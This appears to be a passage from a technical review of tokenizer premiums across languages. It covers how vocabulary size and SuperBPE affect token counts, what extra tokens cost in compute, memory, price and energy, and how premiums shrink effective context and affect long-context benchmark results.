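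The first two properties are harder to interpret as causes. Token length is almost another measure of the result, since longer tokens mean fewer of them. When it is averaged over the whole vocabulary, including tokens that the FLORES text never uses, it explains almost nothing (0.020 at 65,536 tokens). For similarity, Arnett and colleagues counted the tokens that occur in both the training and the test text and divided by the vocabulary size. They concede that this may measure how varied the tokens in the test text are rather than how well the two texts match.

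With a vocabulary of 65,536 tokens, similarity, token length and spaces together explain 29.7% of the variation, leaving about 70% unexplained. The combined figure is far less than the sum of their separate values, so the three factors overlap heavily. Because these correlations cannot establish causes, the team then changed the training text, the vocabulary size and the rule about spaces in turn.

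### Changing one thing at a time

If some languages had high token counts because their training text was poor or did not resemble FLORES, better-matched text should lower those counts. Arnett and colleagues tested this on seven languages with very high counts: Burmese, Cebuano, Chinese, Japanese, Khmer, Luxembourgish and Maltese. For each, they trained new tokenizers on 300 megabytes of text that had an English translation, and trained English tokenizers on the translation.

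Token counts fell by only about 1% on average. Most of that drop came from the smallest vocabulary in the test, and counts rose slightly with a vocabulary of 262,144 tokens. Differences in subject matter are therefore an unlikely explanation for the gaps. The experiment is a weaker test of similarity as the regressions defined it, because the new training text did not raise that measure by a statistically significant amount (p = 0.12).

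**A vocabulary size for each language.** Giving every language the same larger vocabulary lowered token counts but did not significantly reduce the variation between languages. Arnett and colleagues then looked for a different size for each language, chosen so that all would need about the same number of tokens for FLORES:

1. Train tokenizers for a language at sizes from 8,192 to 262,144 and count the FLORES tokens with each.
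2. Fit a curve to the results. Each curve is a power law, which falls steeply at first and then flattens out.
3. Choose a target count, such as 56,000 tokens, and read off the vocabulary size at which the curve reaches it.
4. If the curve never reaches the target within the tested range, use the largest or smallest size, whichever comes closer.
5. Train a new tokenizer at the chosen size and count again.

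The team repeated this for 25 targets between 50,000 and 74,000. At a target of 56,000, the predictions were typically off by about 2,900 tokens, or 5%.

The variance between languages was 85% lower with fitted sizes than with equal ones, so the typical distance from the average shrank by about 60%. This is the largest effect in the study. Judging by the reported statistics, the fitted group seems to have contained only 81 of the 97 languages, so the true reduction could be somewhat different.

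Choosing a separate vocabulary size for each language does not equalize token counts at every target. English, Georgian and Burmese can all reach 52,000 tokens, but German, Telugu and Khmer cannot, because their counts level off above that number as the vocabulary grows. The languages came closest together at a target of 69,000, which nearly all of them can reach. At that target, English and other languages with low counts get a smaller vocabulary than they could use, so the counts are closer partly because these languages are tokenized less efficiently.

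**Merges across spaces.** SuperBPE, which Liu, Hayase and colleagues introduced in 2025, trains a tokenizer in two stages. The first is ordinary BPE, which doesn't merge tokens across spaces. The second allows those merges, so a frequent phrase such as "of the" can become one token. Arnett and colleagues trained SuperBPE tokenizers at six vocabulary sizes from 65,536 upwards, filling 90% of each vocabulary in the first stage and the rest in the second.

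Average token counts fell at all six vocabulary sizes. The share of spaces also became a poorer predictor of the count, with its R² falling from 0.157 to 0.057 at 65,536 tokens and from 0.247 to 0.111 at 262,144. This is good evidence that the rule about spaces is one reason languages with many spaces need more tokens, though not that it is the only one.

The evidence that SuperBPE makes languages more equal is less clear. Arnett and colleagues report less variance with SuperBPE at every size, but the difference is statistically significant at only four of the six. But the ratio of the two variances is above 1 at the five smaller sizes (2.19 at the smallest) and below 1 at the largest (0.75), so neither method can have the lower variance at all six. Training also failed for some languages, so the SuperBPE groups contain 66 to 74 languages, compared with 97 for BPE.

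Combining SuperBPE with fitted vocabulary sizes looks more promising. The team estimated from the curves that nearly all languages could reach the same count at targets between 48,000 and 57,000 tokens, 17 to 30% below the 69,000 that ordinary BPE needed. They did not train these tokenizers.

After these changes, a text's length in characters relative to English and its number of bytes per character still predicted its token count. Relative length was a much stronger predictor. It depends on the language and its spelling, so more training text would not change it.

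### What would remain with equal data

The targets in this study allow a rough estimate of how large premiums would be if data were equal. English can reach 52,000 FLORES tokens, and nearly every other language can reach 69,000 with a vocabulary of 262,144 or less, a ratio of 1.33. English might get below 52,000 with the largest vocabulary, which would make the highest premiums somewhat larger, but they would not reach 5 or 10. When premiums are that high, nearly all of the excess comes from unequal training data and the few vocabulary tokens a language gets as a result. Burmese has a premium of 11.70 with GPT-4's original tokenizer, yet a tokenizer trained only on Burmese can match the English count.

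This estimate assumes that every language has a whole vocabulary to itself. In a shared tokenizer, equal training text would not be enough. If 204 languages split GPT-4o's vocabulary equally, each share would be well below the smallest vocabulary in the experiments. A share that size could not hold all the common Chinese characters, but it could hold every English letter and many frequent English words.

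For languages that are already close to English, much more of the premium would remain. The French premium is 1.36 with GPT-4o's tokenizer. With the French-heavy tokenizers in Serval's tests, it is between 1.12 and 1.20, close to the limit of about 1.15 set by the extra words in French. So somewhat less than half of the excess over 1 seems to come from French itself and the rule about spaces.

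## What do the extra tokens cost in compute, money and time?

Providers charge by the token, so a text with a premium of 2 costs twice as much to send to a model as its English version. The model's computation also roughly doubles for most texts, but for very long ones it grows much faster than the token count because the attention layers relate every token to every other.

### Counting the operations

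A transformer is a stack of layers that represents each token as a list of d numbers, where d is the model's width. A standard layer has about 12d² weights, the numbers a model learns in training. Its attention part has four tables of d² weights each, and its feed-forward part, which handles each token separately, has two tables of 4d² each. A model with L layers therefore has about 12Ld² weights. The models trained for *Tokenizer Choice For LLM Training* have 32 layers and a width of 2,560, which gives 2.5 billion weights. The numbers stored for each vocabulary entry account for the rest of their stated 2.6 billion.

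Processing a text of n tokens takes two kinds of work:

1. Every token passes through every weight, at one multiplication and one addition per weight. That makes 2 × 12Ld² × n = 24Ld²n operations.
2. In each layer, attention compares pairs of tokens and combines them, at about 4d operations per pair. Each token draws only on itself and earlier tokens, so there are about n²/2 pairs. That makes 4d × n²/2 × L = 2Ldn² operations.

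total = 24Ld²n + 2Ldn²

Dividing the attention term by the other gives n/(12d), so the two are equal when n = 12d. Meta's Llama 3 70B has a width of 8,192, so its two terms are equal at about 98,000 tokens.

Suppose the English version of a text has n tokens and the translation has a premium of p. The translation then has pn tokens, and its cost is:

cost relative to English = p × (1 + pn/12d) / (1 + n/12d)

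For a width of 8,192, the formula gives these values:

| English tokens | Attention's share of the English cost | Relative cost at a premium of 2 | Relative cost at a premium of 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1% | 2.02 | 5.20 |
| 10,000 | 9% | 2.18 | 6.85 |
| 98,304 | 50% | 3.00 | 15.00 |
| 1,000,000 | 91% | 3.82 | 23.21 |

Doubling the number of tokens nearly quadruples the computation only for texts of around a million tokens. Santali has a premium of 13.72 under GPT-4o's tokenizer, but in a model of this width, even the Santali version of a 1,000-token English text would take about 15.5 times as much computation as the English, rather than the 188 times given by squaring the premium.

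The formula assumes a dense model, which uses all its weights for every token, and attention that covers the whole text in every layer. Many recent models meet neither assumption. Mixture-of-experts models use only some of their weights for each token, so attention takes as much compute as the rest of the model at a shorter text length. Restricting some layers to nearby tokens increases that length. The formula also omits the final step that turns the model's internal numbers into a choice of token, and it counts operations, which are only loosely related to time and energy.

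### Does doubling the tokens quadruple the cost of training?

*The Token Tax* (Lundin, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) argues that training cost rises with the square of the number of tokens, because attention is quadratic. For a language that needs twice as many tokens as English for the same content, the paper multiplies the cost by 2², which raises its estimate for Llama 3 70B from $24 million to $96 million. At five times as many tokens, the multiplier is 25, which raises the estimate to $600 million and extends a three-month training run to about six years.

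Their worked example wrongly squares the ratio of total token counts, two million in the other language to one million in English. Attention relates tokens only within one sequence, and developers cut training text into sequences of a fixed length. Twice as many tokens fill twice as many sequences, and each sequence takes the same amount of compute as before. The cost therefore doubles, to $48 million for Llama 3 70B, and a fivefold token count raises it to $120 million.

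A developer could also double the length of the sequences so that each still holds as much content. Meta trained Llama 3 on sequences of 8,192 tokens. Doubling both that length and the token count would multiply the cost by 2.15, to about $52 million.

Lundin and colleagues calculate that doubling the token count doubles both the price and the waiting time for inference, the use of a model after training. The price estimate is correct because providers bill in proportion to tokens. Their use of a different scaling rule for training has no basis in the architecture, since a model processes a training sequence in much the same way as a prompt. They also note that languages with high fertility rarely have enough text for training to reach the costs they calculate.

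### German text with an English tokenizer

*Tokenizer Choice For LLM Training*, from 2023, used a formula for training cost that makes the linear relationship explicit:

operations per token = 96Ld² × (1 + s/6d + V/16Ld)

operations per word = operations per token × fertility

Here s is the sequence length and V is the vocabulary size. The factor of 96 is four times the 24 in the formula above because training adds a backward pass, which works out how to adjust the weights and takes about twice as much compute as the forward pass, and because this formula includes a second forward pass, run to save memory. The term s/6d is the compute for attention. It is twice as large as n/12d because the formula counts all pairs of tokens, including those that a language model doesn't use. The last term covers the final choice among V tokens.

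Since s stays fixed, a tokenizer can change the cost per word only through its fertility and its vocabulary size. The study compared English-only tokenizers with ones built from English, German, French, Italian and Spanish. These are some of its costs per word, in billions of operations, for unigram tokenizers:

| Tokenizer | Vocabulary | German text | English text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five languages | 50,000 | 2.91 | 2.58 |
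| English only | 50,000 | 4.75 | 2.42 |
| English only | 100,000 | 4.88 | 2.71 |

The study's headline figure of 68% extra cost compares the first and last rows for German, and part of that increase comes from the larger vocabulary. When both vocabularies have 50,000 tokens, the English-only tokenizer makes German 63% more expensive, while the five-language tokenizer makes English only 7% more expensive.

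The absolute values in the table cannot be right for the models in the study. With their stated dimensions, the formula gives about 24 billion operations per token, and therefore at least that many per word. The 63% is unaffected, because everything in the formula except fertility cancels when the model and the vocabulary size are the same. But it applies to a tokenizer built without any German, which developers now mostly avoid. The German premium with GPT-4o's tokenizer is 1.30.

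### The same budget buys less text

These comparisons assume that a developer has a fixed collection of text and trains on all of it. Many developers instead decide in advance how many tokens to train on. A high premium for a language then doesn't change the training cost, but the model trains on less content in that language.

Suppose a developer sets aside a billion tokens each for English and Hindi, using a tokenizer with GPT-4o's Hindi premium of 1.57. The Hindi tokens hold 1/1.57 = 64% as much content as the English ones. The same number of Odia tokens, with a premium of 5.01, would hold 20% as much.

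The developer could instead include equal amounts of English and Hindi content. Hindi would then take up 61% of the same two-billion-token budget. Each language would get 78% of the content that a billion English tokens hold, so the extra Hindi tokens would also reduce the amount of English.

*Tokenizer Choice For LLM Training* used this kind of budget, training each model on up to about 52 billion tokens regardless of its tokenizer. At equal vocabulary sizes, a model with the English-only unigram tokenizer trained on about 61 German words for every 100 that its five-language counterpart got from the same number of tokens.

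### Waiting for an answer

*Measuring the Inference Energy Efficiency of Open-Weight LLMs across Benchmarks, Reasoning Modes* (2026) describes how a model handles a request in two phases. The model first processes the whole input in parallel, at a speed usually limited by how fast the chip can calculate. It then generates the output one token at a time. Each new token requires the model's weights and the stored results for all earlier tokens, and moving this data in and out of memory often takes longer than the arithmetic.

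The operation count above is therefore a fair guide to how long the first phase takes. The length of the second phase depends mainly on the number of output tokens, since each token takes one step. At an assumed 50 tokens per second, an English answer of 200 tokens takes 4 seconds. With the premiums of GPT-4o's tokenizer, the same answer would take 6.3 seconds in Hindi, 20 seconds in Odia and 55 seconds in Santali.

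Somide calculates delays in the same way but uses the fertility ratio, so the results apply to answers with the same number of words, not necessarily the same content.

All these delays are calculations that assume every token takes equally long. Some services speed up generation with a drafter, a small model that proposes several tokens for the large model to check at once. A drafter that predicts English better than Odia would save less time in Odia, so the gap in generation time would be larger than the token premium. *Multilinguality at the Edge* (2026), a survey of language models for the Global South, reports that tuning drafters to the target language can speed up tasks such as translation.

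### Memory for earlier tokens

The stored results for earlier tokens are called the key-value cache. For each token, every layer keeps two lists of numbers, a key and a value, so that the model doesn't have to recompute them at every step. Most current models share these lists among groups of attention heads (parts of a layer that compare tokens in parallel), so the size depends on the number of key-value heads:

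bytes per token = 2 × layers × key-value heads × numbers per head × bytes per number

TinyLlama has 22 layers, each with 4 key-value heads. Each head stores a 64-number key and a 64-number value, at two bytes per number, so the key-value cache takes 2 × 22 × 4 × 64 × 2 = 22,528 bytes per token.

Pramod used this size to estimate how much memory different scripts need. A 30-word sentence takes about 75 tokens in Latin script and 713 in Kannada, a script of southern India. The difference is about 14 MB per sentence, which is small compared with the memory used by the model's weights. With 32 such sentences in memory at once, the cache takes 52 MB in Latin script and 490 MB in Kannada. A developer who tests memory use only on short English inputs would miss this difference.

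The ratio between the scripts is rough. At Pramod's own fertility for Latin script, about 1.34, 30 words would take 40 tokens instead of 75, which makes the gap per word larger. But Kannada tends to use fewer and longer words than English, so the gap for the same content is smaller than the gap per word.

In a larger model such as Llama 3 70B, which has 80 layers, each with 8 key-value heads of 128 numbers, the cache takes up about 328 KB per token. A document of 10,000 English tokens needs 3.3 GB, and its French translation, at Llama 3's premium of 1.58, needs 5.2 GB. A server with 40 GB free for the cache could hold twelve such English documents at once but only seven French ones.

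Longer token sequences raise the provider's cost per request because servers usually process requests in batches. The chip can use each reading of the model's weights for the whole batch. When sequences are longer, fewer requests fit in a batch, so each request accounts for a larger share of the cost. Users don't see this directly, since the price per token is the same in every language.

### What users pay

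Research on these bills began with *Do All Languages Cost the Same?* (Ahia, Kumar and colleagues, 2023), which tested OpenAI's API, the paid service that lets developers use a model in their own software, on benchmarks in 22 languages. Speakers of many of the languages paid more and got poorer results, and they tended to live in regions where the API was already less affordable.

Somide gives a more recent price for GPT-5 of $2.50 per million input tokens and $10 per million output tokens on 12 June 2026. Somide's largest example is a chat service with a million queries a month, in which each query and each answer has the content of 1,000 English words. In English, each exchange costs about 1.5 cents and the service about $183,000 a year.

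Somide multiplies that by fertility ratios to get the bills for other languages. GPT-5 has the same tokenizer as GPT-4o, so Câmara's premiums on the Declaration give a second estimate:

| Language | Annual bill from the fertility ratio | Annual bill from the premium |
|---|---|---|
| English | $183,000 | $183,000 |
| Kinyarwanda | $343,000 | $269,000 |
| Zulu | $412,000 | $296,000 |
| Wolof | $277,000 | $323,000 |
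| Amharic | $1,345,000 | $1,235,000 |

Chat messages may have different premiums from the Declaration, but both methods put the Amharic service above a million dollars.

The choice of model can matter more than the language. At the prices Somide lists, the Amharic service would cost $49,500 a year with Gemma 4 and $20,200 with Llama 4, far less than the English service costs with GPT-5. For the Amharic service, Gemma 4 would cost about 27 times less than GPT-5, with a factor of 3 coming from fewer tokens and a factor of 9 from lower prices. (Somide attributes a factor of 6.4 to price, but that compares only input-token prices.) These comparisons don't measure whether the cheaper models answer as well in Amharic.

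Somide also notes that African companies pay for these services in dollars. Between January 2024 and June 2026 the price of a dollar rose from about 900 to 1,360 Nigerian naira, so the naira bill for the same number of tokens grew by 51%. For Ethiopia, Somide multiplies the Amharic fertility ratio by 1.7 to account for the fall of the birr and gets a combined increase of about 12.5 times. That figure compares an Amharic service in 2026 with an English one in 2024. Within Ethiopia, the weaker birr raises the cost of English and Amharic services by the same factor, so the ratio between them doesn't change.

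Most requests also contain some text that stays in English, so the bill rises by less than the premium. Suppose a developer sends GPT-5 1,000 tokens of English instructions with every question, and that the question and the answer would each take 200 tokens in English. At $2.50 per million input tokens and $10 per million output tokens, the English request costs half a cent. In Odia, the question and the answer take 1,002 tokens each and the instructions still take 1,000, so the request costs 1.5 cents, three times as much, with a premium of 5.

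### Which language a model reasons in

Reasoning models write out long intermediate steps before they answer, and providers generally charge for these steps as output. The language of the reasoning can therefore affect the bill more than the language of the answer. Suppose a model writes 7,000 tokens of reasoning in English, then an answer that takes 200 tokens in English or 1,002 in Odia. Answering in Odia instead of English increases the total output from 7,200 tokens to 8,002, or by 11%. If the model also reasons in Odia, with the same content in every step, the output is five times as long as it would be entirely in English.

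A model might also take more or fewer steps in one language than in another, which tokenizer measurements can't show. *Language-Conditioned Token and Reasoning Efficiency in Large Language Models* (2026) proposes measuring tokens, waiting time and energy when models reason in different languages, but has no results yet.

### From tokens to energy

*Multilinguality at the Edge* treats the cost of inference, including its energy, as directly proportional to the length of the input and output. That is a reasonable first estimate, but the energy per token is not constant. For an answer, the comparison with English has three factors:

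energy relative to English = relative amount of content in the answer × premium × relative energy per token

If a model uses six times as much energy to answer in a language with a token premium of 3, the premium accounts for a threefold increase. The remaining doubling may come from a longer answer, more energy per token, or both.

Dividing the measured energy by the number of tokens, in each language, shows how much each possibility contributes.

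Long outputs can raise the energy per token. *Where Do the Joules Go?* (2026) compared problem solving with ordinary conversation on Nvidia's B200 chips. Problem solving took about 10 times as many output tokens per response but 25 times as much energy, or about 2.5 times as much per token. The longer sequences filled the memory and forced smaller batches. With one model, Qwen 3 32B, each token took more energy in long sequences even at the same batch size. The paper did not compare languages, but a high premium also lengthens sequences and could have the same effect on a busy server.

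Short outputs can have the opposite effect, because the energy for processing the input is spread over few tokens. *Characterization of Request and Token Energy Costs for LLM Inference Workloads* (2026) measured a small Llama model with inputs of about 4,000 tokens, in batches of 16. Raising the output from 10 tokens to 512 increased the total energy only fivefold, from 1.19 to 5.93 kilojoules, while the energy per token fell from 7.46 joules to 0.72. If energy rises linearly between those points, going from 10 output tokens to 20 adds only about 8%. A real translation would usually lengthen the input too, which would add more energy.

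Longer inputs also reduce the benefit of batching. In the same study, with 10 output tokens, a batch of 16 cut energy per token by a factor of 6.31 compared with a single request when the input had 512 tokens, but by a factor of only 1.17 when it had about 4,000. A premium of 8 would lengthen a 512-token input to about 4,000 tokens.

*Measuring the Inference Energy Efficiency of Open-Weight LLMs across Benchmarks, Reasoning Modes* explains that when a server works through a fixed set of questions, the short answers finish first and the last tokens of the long ones come from a nearly empty batch. Each of those tokens takes more energy. In a test that mixes languages, many of them would belong to the languages with the highest premiums, so those languages would appear to use more energy than they would on a server with a steady stream of requests.

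## What do longer sequences do to long-context ability?

A model's context window is the largest number of tokens it can take into account at once. Dividing it by a language's premium gives the effective context, which is the amount of content that fits, expressed in English tokens:

effective context = window / premium

At a premium of 4, a window of 128,000 tokens holds what 32,000 tokens hold in English. With GPT-4o's tokenizer, a window of that size gives these values:

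| Language | Premium | Effective context |
|---|---|---|
| English | 1.00 | 128,000 |
| French | 1.36 | 94,000 |
| Hindi | 1.57 | 82,000 |
| Odia | 5.01 | 26,000 |
| Santali | 13.72 | 9,300 |

Petrov and colleagues warned in 2023 that speakers of some languages could give a model texts more than ten times as long as speakers of other languages could. Somide measures context in characters, multiplying the context window by the average number of characters per token, and finds that N'Ko gets as little as 11% of the context that English does. Counting characters would understate the context of languages such as Japanese, which need far fewer characters than English for the same content.

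### Documents, chats and search results

Suppose a contract takes 100,000 tokens in English. It fits in the 128,000-token window with room for questions. The Hindi translation takes 157,000 tokens, so almost a fifth of it does not fit. The Odia translation takes 501,000, so three quarters of it does not fit.

If a question and its answer in a chat take 500 tokens in English, the context window holds 256 such exchanges, but only 51 in Odia. Chat software often drops the oldest messages when the window is full, so an Odia speaker's first messages disappear after about a fifth as many exchanges.

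Many systems search a collection of documents and paste the best passages into the prompt. If a developer reserves 8,000 tokens for passages that take 400 tokens each in English, 20 fit in English, 12 in Hindi and 3 in Odia. The models that search the collection also have limited context windows. *Granite Embedding Multilingual R2 Models* (2026) notes that a search model with a 32,000-token window can encode only half as much text as a competitor with the same window if its tokenizer has twice the fertility.

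Output limits also allow less content in languages that need more tokens. A 10,000-token limit fits an Odia answer with about as much content as 2,000 tokens of English, or less if the model's reasoning counts towards the limit.

### Three reasons for a lower score

A model may do worse on a long Odia text than on its English original because part of the Odia text does not fit. It may also do worse because related facts lie further apart. Two facts 10,000 tokens apart in English are about 50,000 apart in Odia, and models are often weaker over longer distances. Or the model may simply know little Odia, which is not an effect of length. These explanations predict different results:

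| Cause | Short text | Long text, equal tokens | Long text, equal content |
|---|---|---|---|
| Part of the text does not fit | No gap | No gap | Gap appears once the translation exceeds the window |
| Facts lie more tokens apart | Little or no gap | No gap | Gap grows with length |
| The model knows the language poorly | Gap | Gap | Gap |

A test that gives every language 128,000 tokens therefore cannot detect either effect of the premium. It may even favour languages with high premiums, because their prompts contain less text to search.

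### The effect of distance alone

Experiments in English can isolate the effect of distance between the facts and the question, because researchers can add tokens without changing the language. In *Context Length Alone Hurts LLM Performance Despite Perfect Retrieval*, Du, Tian and colleagues (2025) inserted filler between the facts and the question in ordinary test problems. In separate runs, they asked the models to recite the problem word for word, to check that the models could still find it.

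When filler extended the inputs to 30,000 tokens, Llama 3.1 8B recited 970 of 1,000 multiple-choice problems perfectly, about as many as without filler, but its accuracy in answering them fell by 24.2%. Accuracy also fell when the filler was blank space, and when the researchers masked the filler so that the model could not attend to it.

A premium of 4 would stretch a distance of 7,500 tokens to 30,000, and Du and colleagues tested both distances with blank space. Some of their results, in percent correct:

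| Model and task | No filler | 7,500 blank tokens | 30,000 blank tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, school mathematics | 87.8 | 80.8 | 80.8 |
| GPT-4o, multiple-choice knowledge | 82.4 | 80.3 | 81.4 |
| Gemini, school mathematics | 83.2 | 90.9 | 89.4 |
| Claude 3.5, multiple-choice knowledge | 82.2 | 40.5 | 14.6 |

GPT-4o's mathematics score fell 7 points with the first 7,500 tokens of filler and did not fall further when the distance quadrupled. Claude 3.5 lost another 26 points over that same increase. Its final score is well below the 25% expected from guessing among four options, so it probably failed to choose an option on many questions. Gemini did better with filler than without it.

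How much a longer distance reduces accuracy therefore depends heavily on the model and the task, and no single formula predicts the loss from a language's token premium. Translating a text also differs from padding it with blank space, because the model has to read the extra tokens and the facts themselves take more tokens.

### Tests with equal numbers of tokens

*One ruler to measure them all* (Kim, Russell and colleagues, 2025) presents ONERULER, the broadest multilingual test of long inputs. It covers 26 languages and seven tasks. Five are needle-in-a-haystack tasks, in which the model must find sentences containing "magic numbers" that have been hidden in a book. In the other two, the model must identify the most common words in a long list. Prompts have 8,000, 32,000, 64,000 or 128,000 tokens, with 50 examples per task at each length in each language.

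Kim and colleagues tested six models in all the languages and compared the five languages with the largest Wikipedias to the five with the smallest. The gap in average accuracy grew from 11 points at 8,000 tokens to 34 at 128,000.

Kim and colleagues counted length with each model's own tokenizer, so Tamil and English prompts had the same number of tokens. Tamil's premium therefore could not have made its prompts longer, even though this growing gap looks like what longer distances would produce. Kim and colleagues suggest that developers use too little text in these languages when they train models to handle long inputs. If so, poor knowledge of a language can produce a gap that widens with length.

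The books may also have contributed. Nine of the 26 have fewer than 128,000 tokens with GPT-4o's tokenizer, and the Korean one has only 12,279. The nine include the books in Danish, Swahili and Sesotho, three of the five languages in the bottom group. o3-mini uses the same tokenizer, so its longest prompts in these languages must have repeated text or fallen short of the stated length.

The ranking of languages also matches token counts poorly. In the two longest settings, Polish came first on the needle tasks with 88%, and English came sixth with 83.9%. Chinese came fourth from last with 62.1%, even though it has a lower token premium than most languages. Part of Polish's lead over English may come from one model, o3-mini, which scored 92% in Polish but 67% in English at 128,000 tokens. It often answered that the text contained no magic number when there was one.

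Another experiment changed only the language of the instructions. With Korean books at 128,000 tokens, switching the instructions from Korean to English raised average accuracy from 61% to 78%. With English books at 64,000 tokens, switching the instructions from English to Korean lowered it from 91% to 71%. Length cannot explain these changes, because the instructions make up a tiny part of the prompt.

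Agrawal, Dang and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating Multilingual Long-Context Models for Retrieval and Reasoning*, also set prompt length in tokens, from 2,000 to 64,000. They hid one to three magic numbers in BBC news articles in English, Vietnamese, Indonesian, Swahili and Somali. When they hid more than one, the model had to find the largest. With one number, the best models scored about 96% in English and 36% in Somali, and with three they scored 40% and 0%.

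Agrawal and colleagues conclude that models do better when their tokenizers split words into fewer pieces, but their figures support this only weakly. The GPT-4 and Claude 3 tokenizers both use more tokens per word in Vietnamese than in Indonesian (2.08 against 1.92 for GPT-4, 2.89 against 2.33 for Claude 3), yet the models generally did better in Vietnamese. The languages with the highest fertility often also had the least training text, as Lundin and colleagues also point out. All languages got the same number of tokens in this test, so any effect of splitting would have to come from something other than length.

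### Changing the needle or the haystack

*Multilingual Needle in a Haystack* (Hengle, Bajpai and colleagues, 2024) covers tests of four small open models in seven languages, always with English questions. Each prompt contained one passage with the answer and other passages on similar subjects. Adding more of these other passages lengthened the prompt from 4,000 to 32,000 tokens.

When only the passage with the answer changed from English to another language, accuracy fell moderately for German and Spanish and much more for Chinese and Arabic. Translating one passage hardly changes the length of the whole prompt, so this loss comes mainly from the model reading those languages less well. When the answer stayed in English and the surrounding passages changed language, accuracy stayed about the same.

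That second result would be good evidence against a distance effect if the translated passages made the prompt longer, but the paper's main text doesn't make clear whether they did. It states that the content stays the same across languages, but it also gives prompt sizes in tokens. The content and the token count cannot both stay constant if Arabic takes more tokens than English.

Longer inputs lowered accuracy even when the language stayed the same. Averaged over the languages, Mistral 7B answered 57.9% of the questions correctly with no other passages, 48.5% at 4,000 tokens and 39.7% at 32,000. Hengle and colleagues define a model's "effective length" as the longest input at which it keeps at least 75% of its original accuracy. For Mistral it was 8,000 tokens, a quarter of the window. Effective length measures how well a model uses its window, unlike effective context, which measures only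 how much content fits.

### Tests with equal content

A test can detect an effect of the premium only if it gives each language the same content and lets the number of tokens vary. *MGAL* (Li, Xu and colleagues, 2026) does this with United Nations reports in the organisation's six official languages. Each report has the same numbered paragraphs and matching sentences in every language. The reports run from 8,000 to 128,000 tokens, and the tasks range from questions about a single paragraph to summaries and translations.

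The single-paragraph questions have four options, and the model gets the whole report. Without the report, average accuracy across the 12 models tested fell from 73% to 31%, so the answers come mostly from the text and not from what the models already knew. GPT-5 uses GPT-4o's tokenizer, and Gemma 3 has its own, so Serval's premiums for news text can stand beside their scores:

| Language | Premium, GPT-4o's tokenizer | GPT-5 accuracy | Premium, Gemma 3's tokenizer | Gemma 3 27B accuracy |
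|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 1.00 | 81.3% | 1.00 | 72.3% |
| Chinese | 1.26 | 78.3% | 1.09 | 66.9% |
| Spanish | 1.26 | 80.8% | 1.23 | 67.9% |
| French | 1.36 | 82.3% | 1.41 | 67.9% |
| Arabic | 1.43 | 78.5% | 1.52 | 65.4% |

The scores do not fall steadily as the premium rises. GPT-5 did best in French, which takes more tokens than Chinese or Spanish. Gemma 3 did slightly worse in Chinese than in French, although its Chinese premium is only 1.09. With 420 questions per language, each score has a margin of error of roughly 4 points, so most of the differences among the non-English languages may be due to chance.

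MGAL's results do not rule out an effect at high premiums, since all the premiums in the table are close to 1.5 or below. If doubling or quadrupling the distance does not hurt some models' performance, the effect of a 40% increase would be hard to detect. Testing Odia, Amharic or Santali would be more informative, but parallel documents this long are rare in such languages. Few researchers test them on more than a handful of tasks. *The State and Fate of Multilingual, Contextual Evaluation in the NLP World* (2026), an audit of 51 benchmarks, finds that low-resource languages appear in only one to three task categories, compared with 14 for high-resource languages.

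Kim and colleagues ran a second version of ONERULER in which they set the length of each text with GPT-4's original tokenizer and gave the same text to every model. This equalizes content between models but not between languages. A Tamil text of 128,000 tokens by that count has only 33,249 with the tokenizer of OpenAI's newer models. At that tokenizer's Tamil premium of 1.98, the text holds about as much content as 17,000 tokens of English, while the English prompts held the full 128,000.

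The gap between high- and low-resource languages still grew with length in this version. For o3-mini, the longest Tamil prompt was much shorter than the longest English one in both tokens and content, so a longer prompt could not explain a lower Tamil score.

### The missing comparison

All these tests compare different languages, different models or both. To isolate the effect of extra tokens, researchers would need two models that differ only in their tokenizers, for example one with an Odia premium of 5 and one with a premium of 1.4. Both models would train on the same text and then answer the same questions about the same short and long Odia documents.

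Some difference might appear even on the short documents, because a tokenizer also determines which pieces of words the model learns and how much computation goes into each sentence. Any further difference that appears as the documents get longer would be the effect of length. If the gap grew while both versions still fitted in the context window, distance would be the likely cause.

The closest existing studies vary the tokenizer and control the model's training, but they do not focus on long documents. *Adapting Small Language Models to Romanized Nepali* (2026) reviews several of these studies and describes mixed results. In one, better compression accompanied better performance, but in another, the tokenizer that produced the fewest tokens did not produce the best model. Du and colleagues kept the tokenizer, model, language and problem the same and added filler to lengthen the input.

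An experiment that takes less compute would give one existing model the same text twice, once split normally and once split into smaller pieces. Byte-level vocabularies allow this because they contain single bytes as well as longer tokens. But the model would rarely have seen such splits during training, so a lower score could come from the unfamiliar splits as well as from the greater distance between parts of the text.

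Extra tokens might also do harm during training. In their report on the Teuken models, Ali and colleagues argue that high fertility keeps a model with a small window from learning connections between distant parts of a text. Their models have a sequence length of 4,096 tokens. For a language with a premium of 2, that holds only as much content as 2,048 tokens of English, so no training sequence contains connections that span more than that. The argument is plausible, but they do not test it separately from the tokenizer's other effects.

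### Do windows of a million tokens solve the problem?

A window of a million tokens makes it much easier to fit long texts. Even at Santali's premium of 13.72, it holds as much text as about 73,000 tokens do in English, enough for most reports and articles. A book may still not fit. Louisa May Alcott's novel *Little Women*, the English book in ONERULER, has 233,668 tokens with GPT-4o's tokenizer. At the premiums above, a Hindi translation would take about 367,000 tokens and fit easily, but an Odia one would take about 1.17 million.

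Even with a larger window, the user still pays for the extra tokens, and the model still has to process and store them.

Even when a longer sequence fits in the context window, the model's answer may be worse. Gemini 1.5, which Agrawal and colleagues list with a window of 10 million tokens, was the most reliable model in their test, but its accuracy still fell as prompts grew towards 64,000 tokens, less than 1% of that window. Du and colleagues also found losses well within the lengths that developers advertised.

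MGAL provides more recent evidence, from models such as GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4. In one task, the model had to choose the right sentence for each of several gaps in a report. Accuracy was higher for gaps near the instructions than for gaps further away, and moving the instructions to another part of the report moved the advantage with them. Position in the report also mattered on the single-paragraph questions, where models did best when the answer was near the beginning or end and worst when it was in the middle.

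These models all date from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones may lose less. But a larger context window alone isn't evidence of that, because a model can accept more tokens without using them any better.

Du and colleagues found a partial remedy that needs no new tokenizer. They had the model copy out the relevant facts and then answer from this much shorter text. This raised GPT-4o's accuracy by up to 4% on RULER, the English test that ONERULER extends. In Odia, the copied facts would still take about five times as many tokens as in English, but they would be next to the question instead of tens of thousands of tokens away.

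## Do languages with more tokens per word get worse answers?

Rust and colleagues compared mBERT's tokenizer with single-language ones and reported that better tokenizers and higher accuracy went together. Many later papers cite them for the idea that fertility predicts how well a model works in a language. But mBERT fills in missing words instead of writing text, and Chiu notes that the relationship is unclear for models that generate text.

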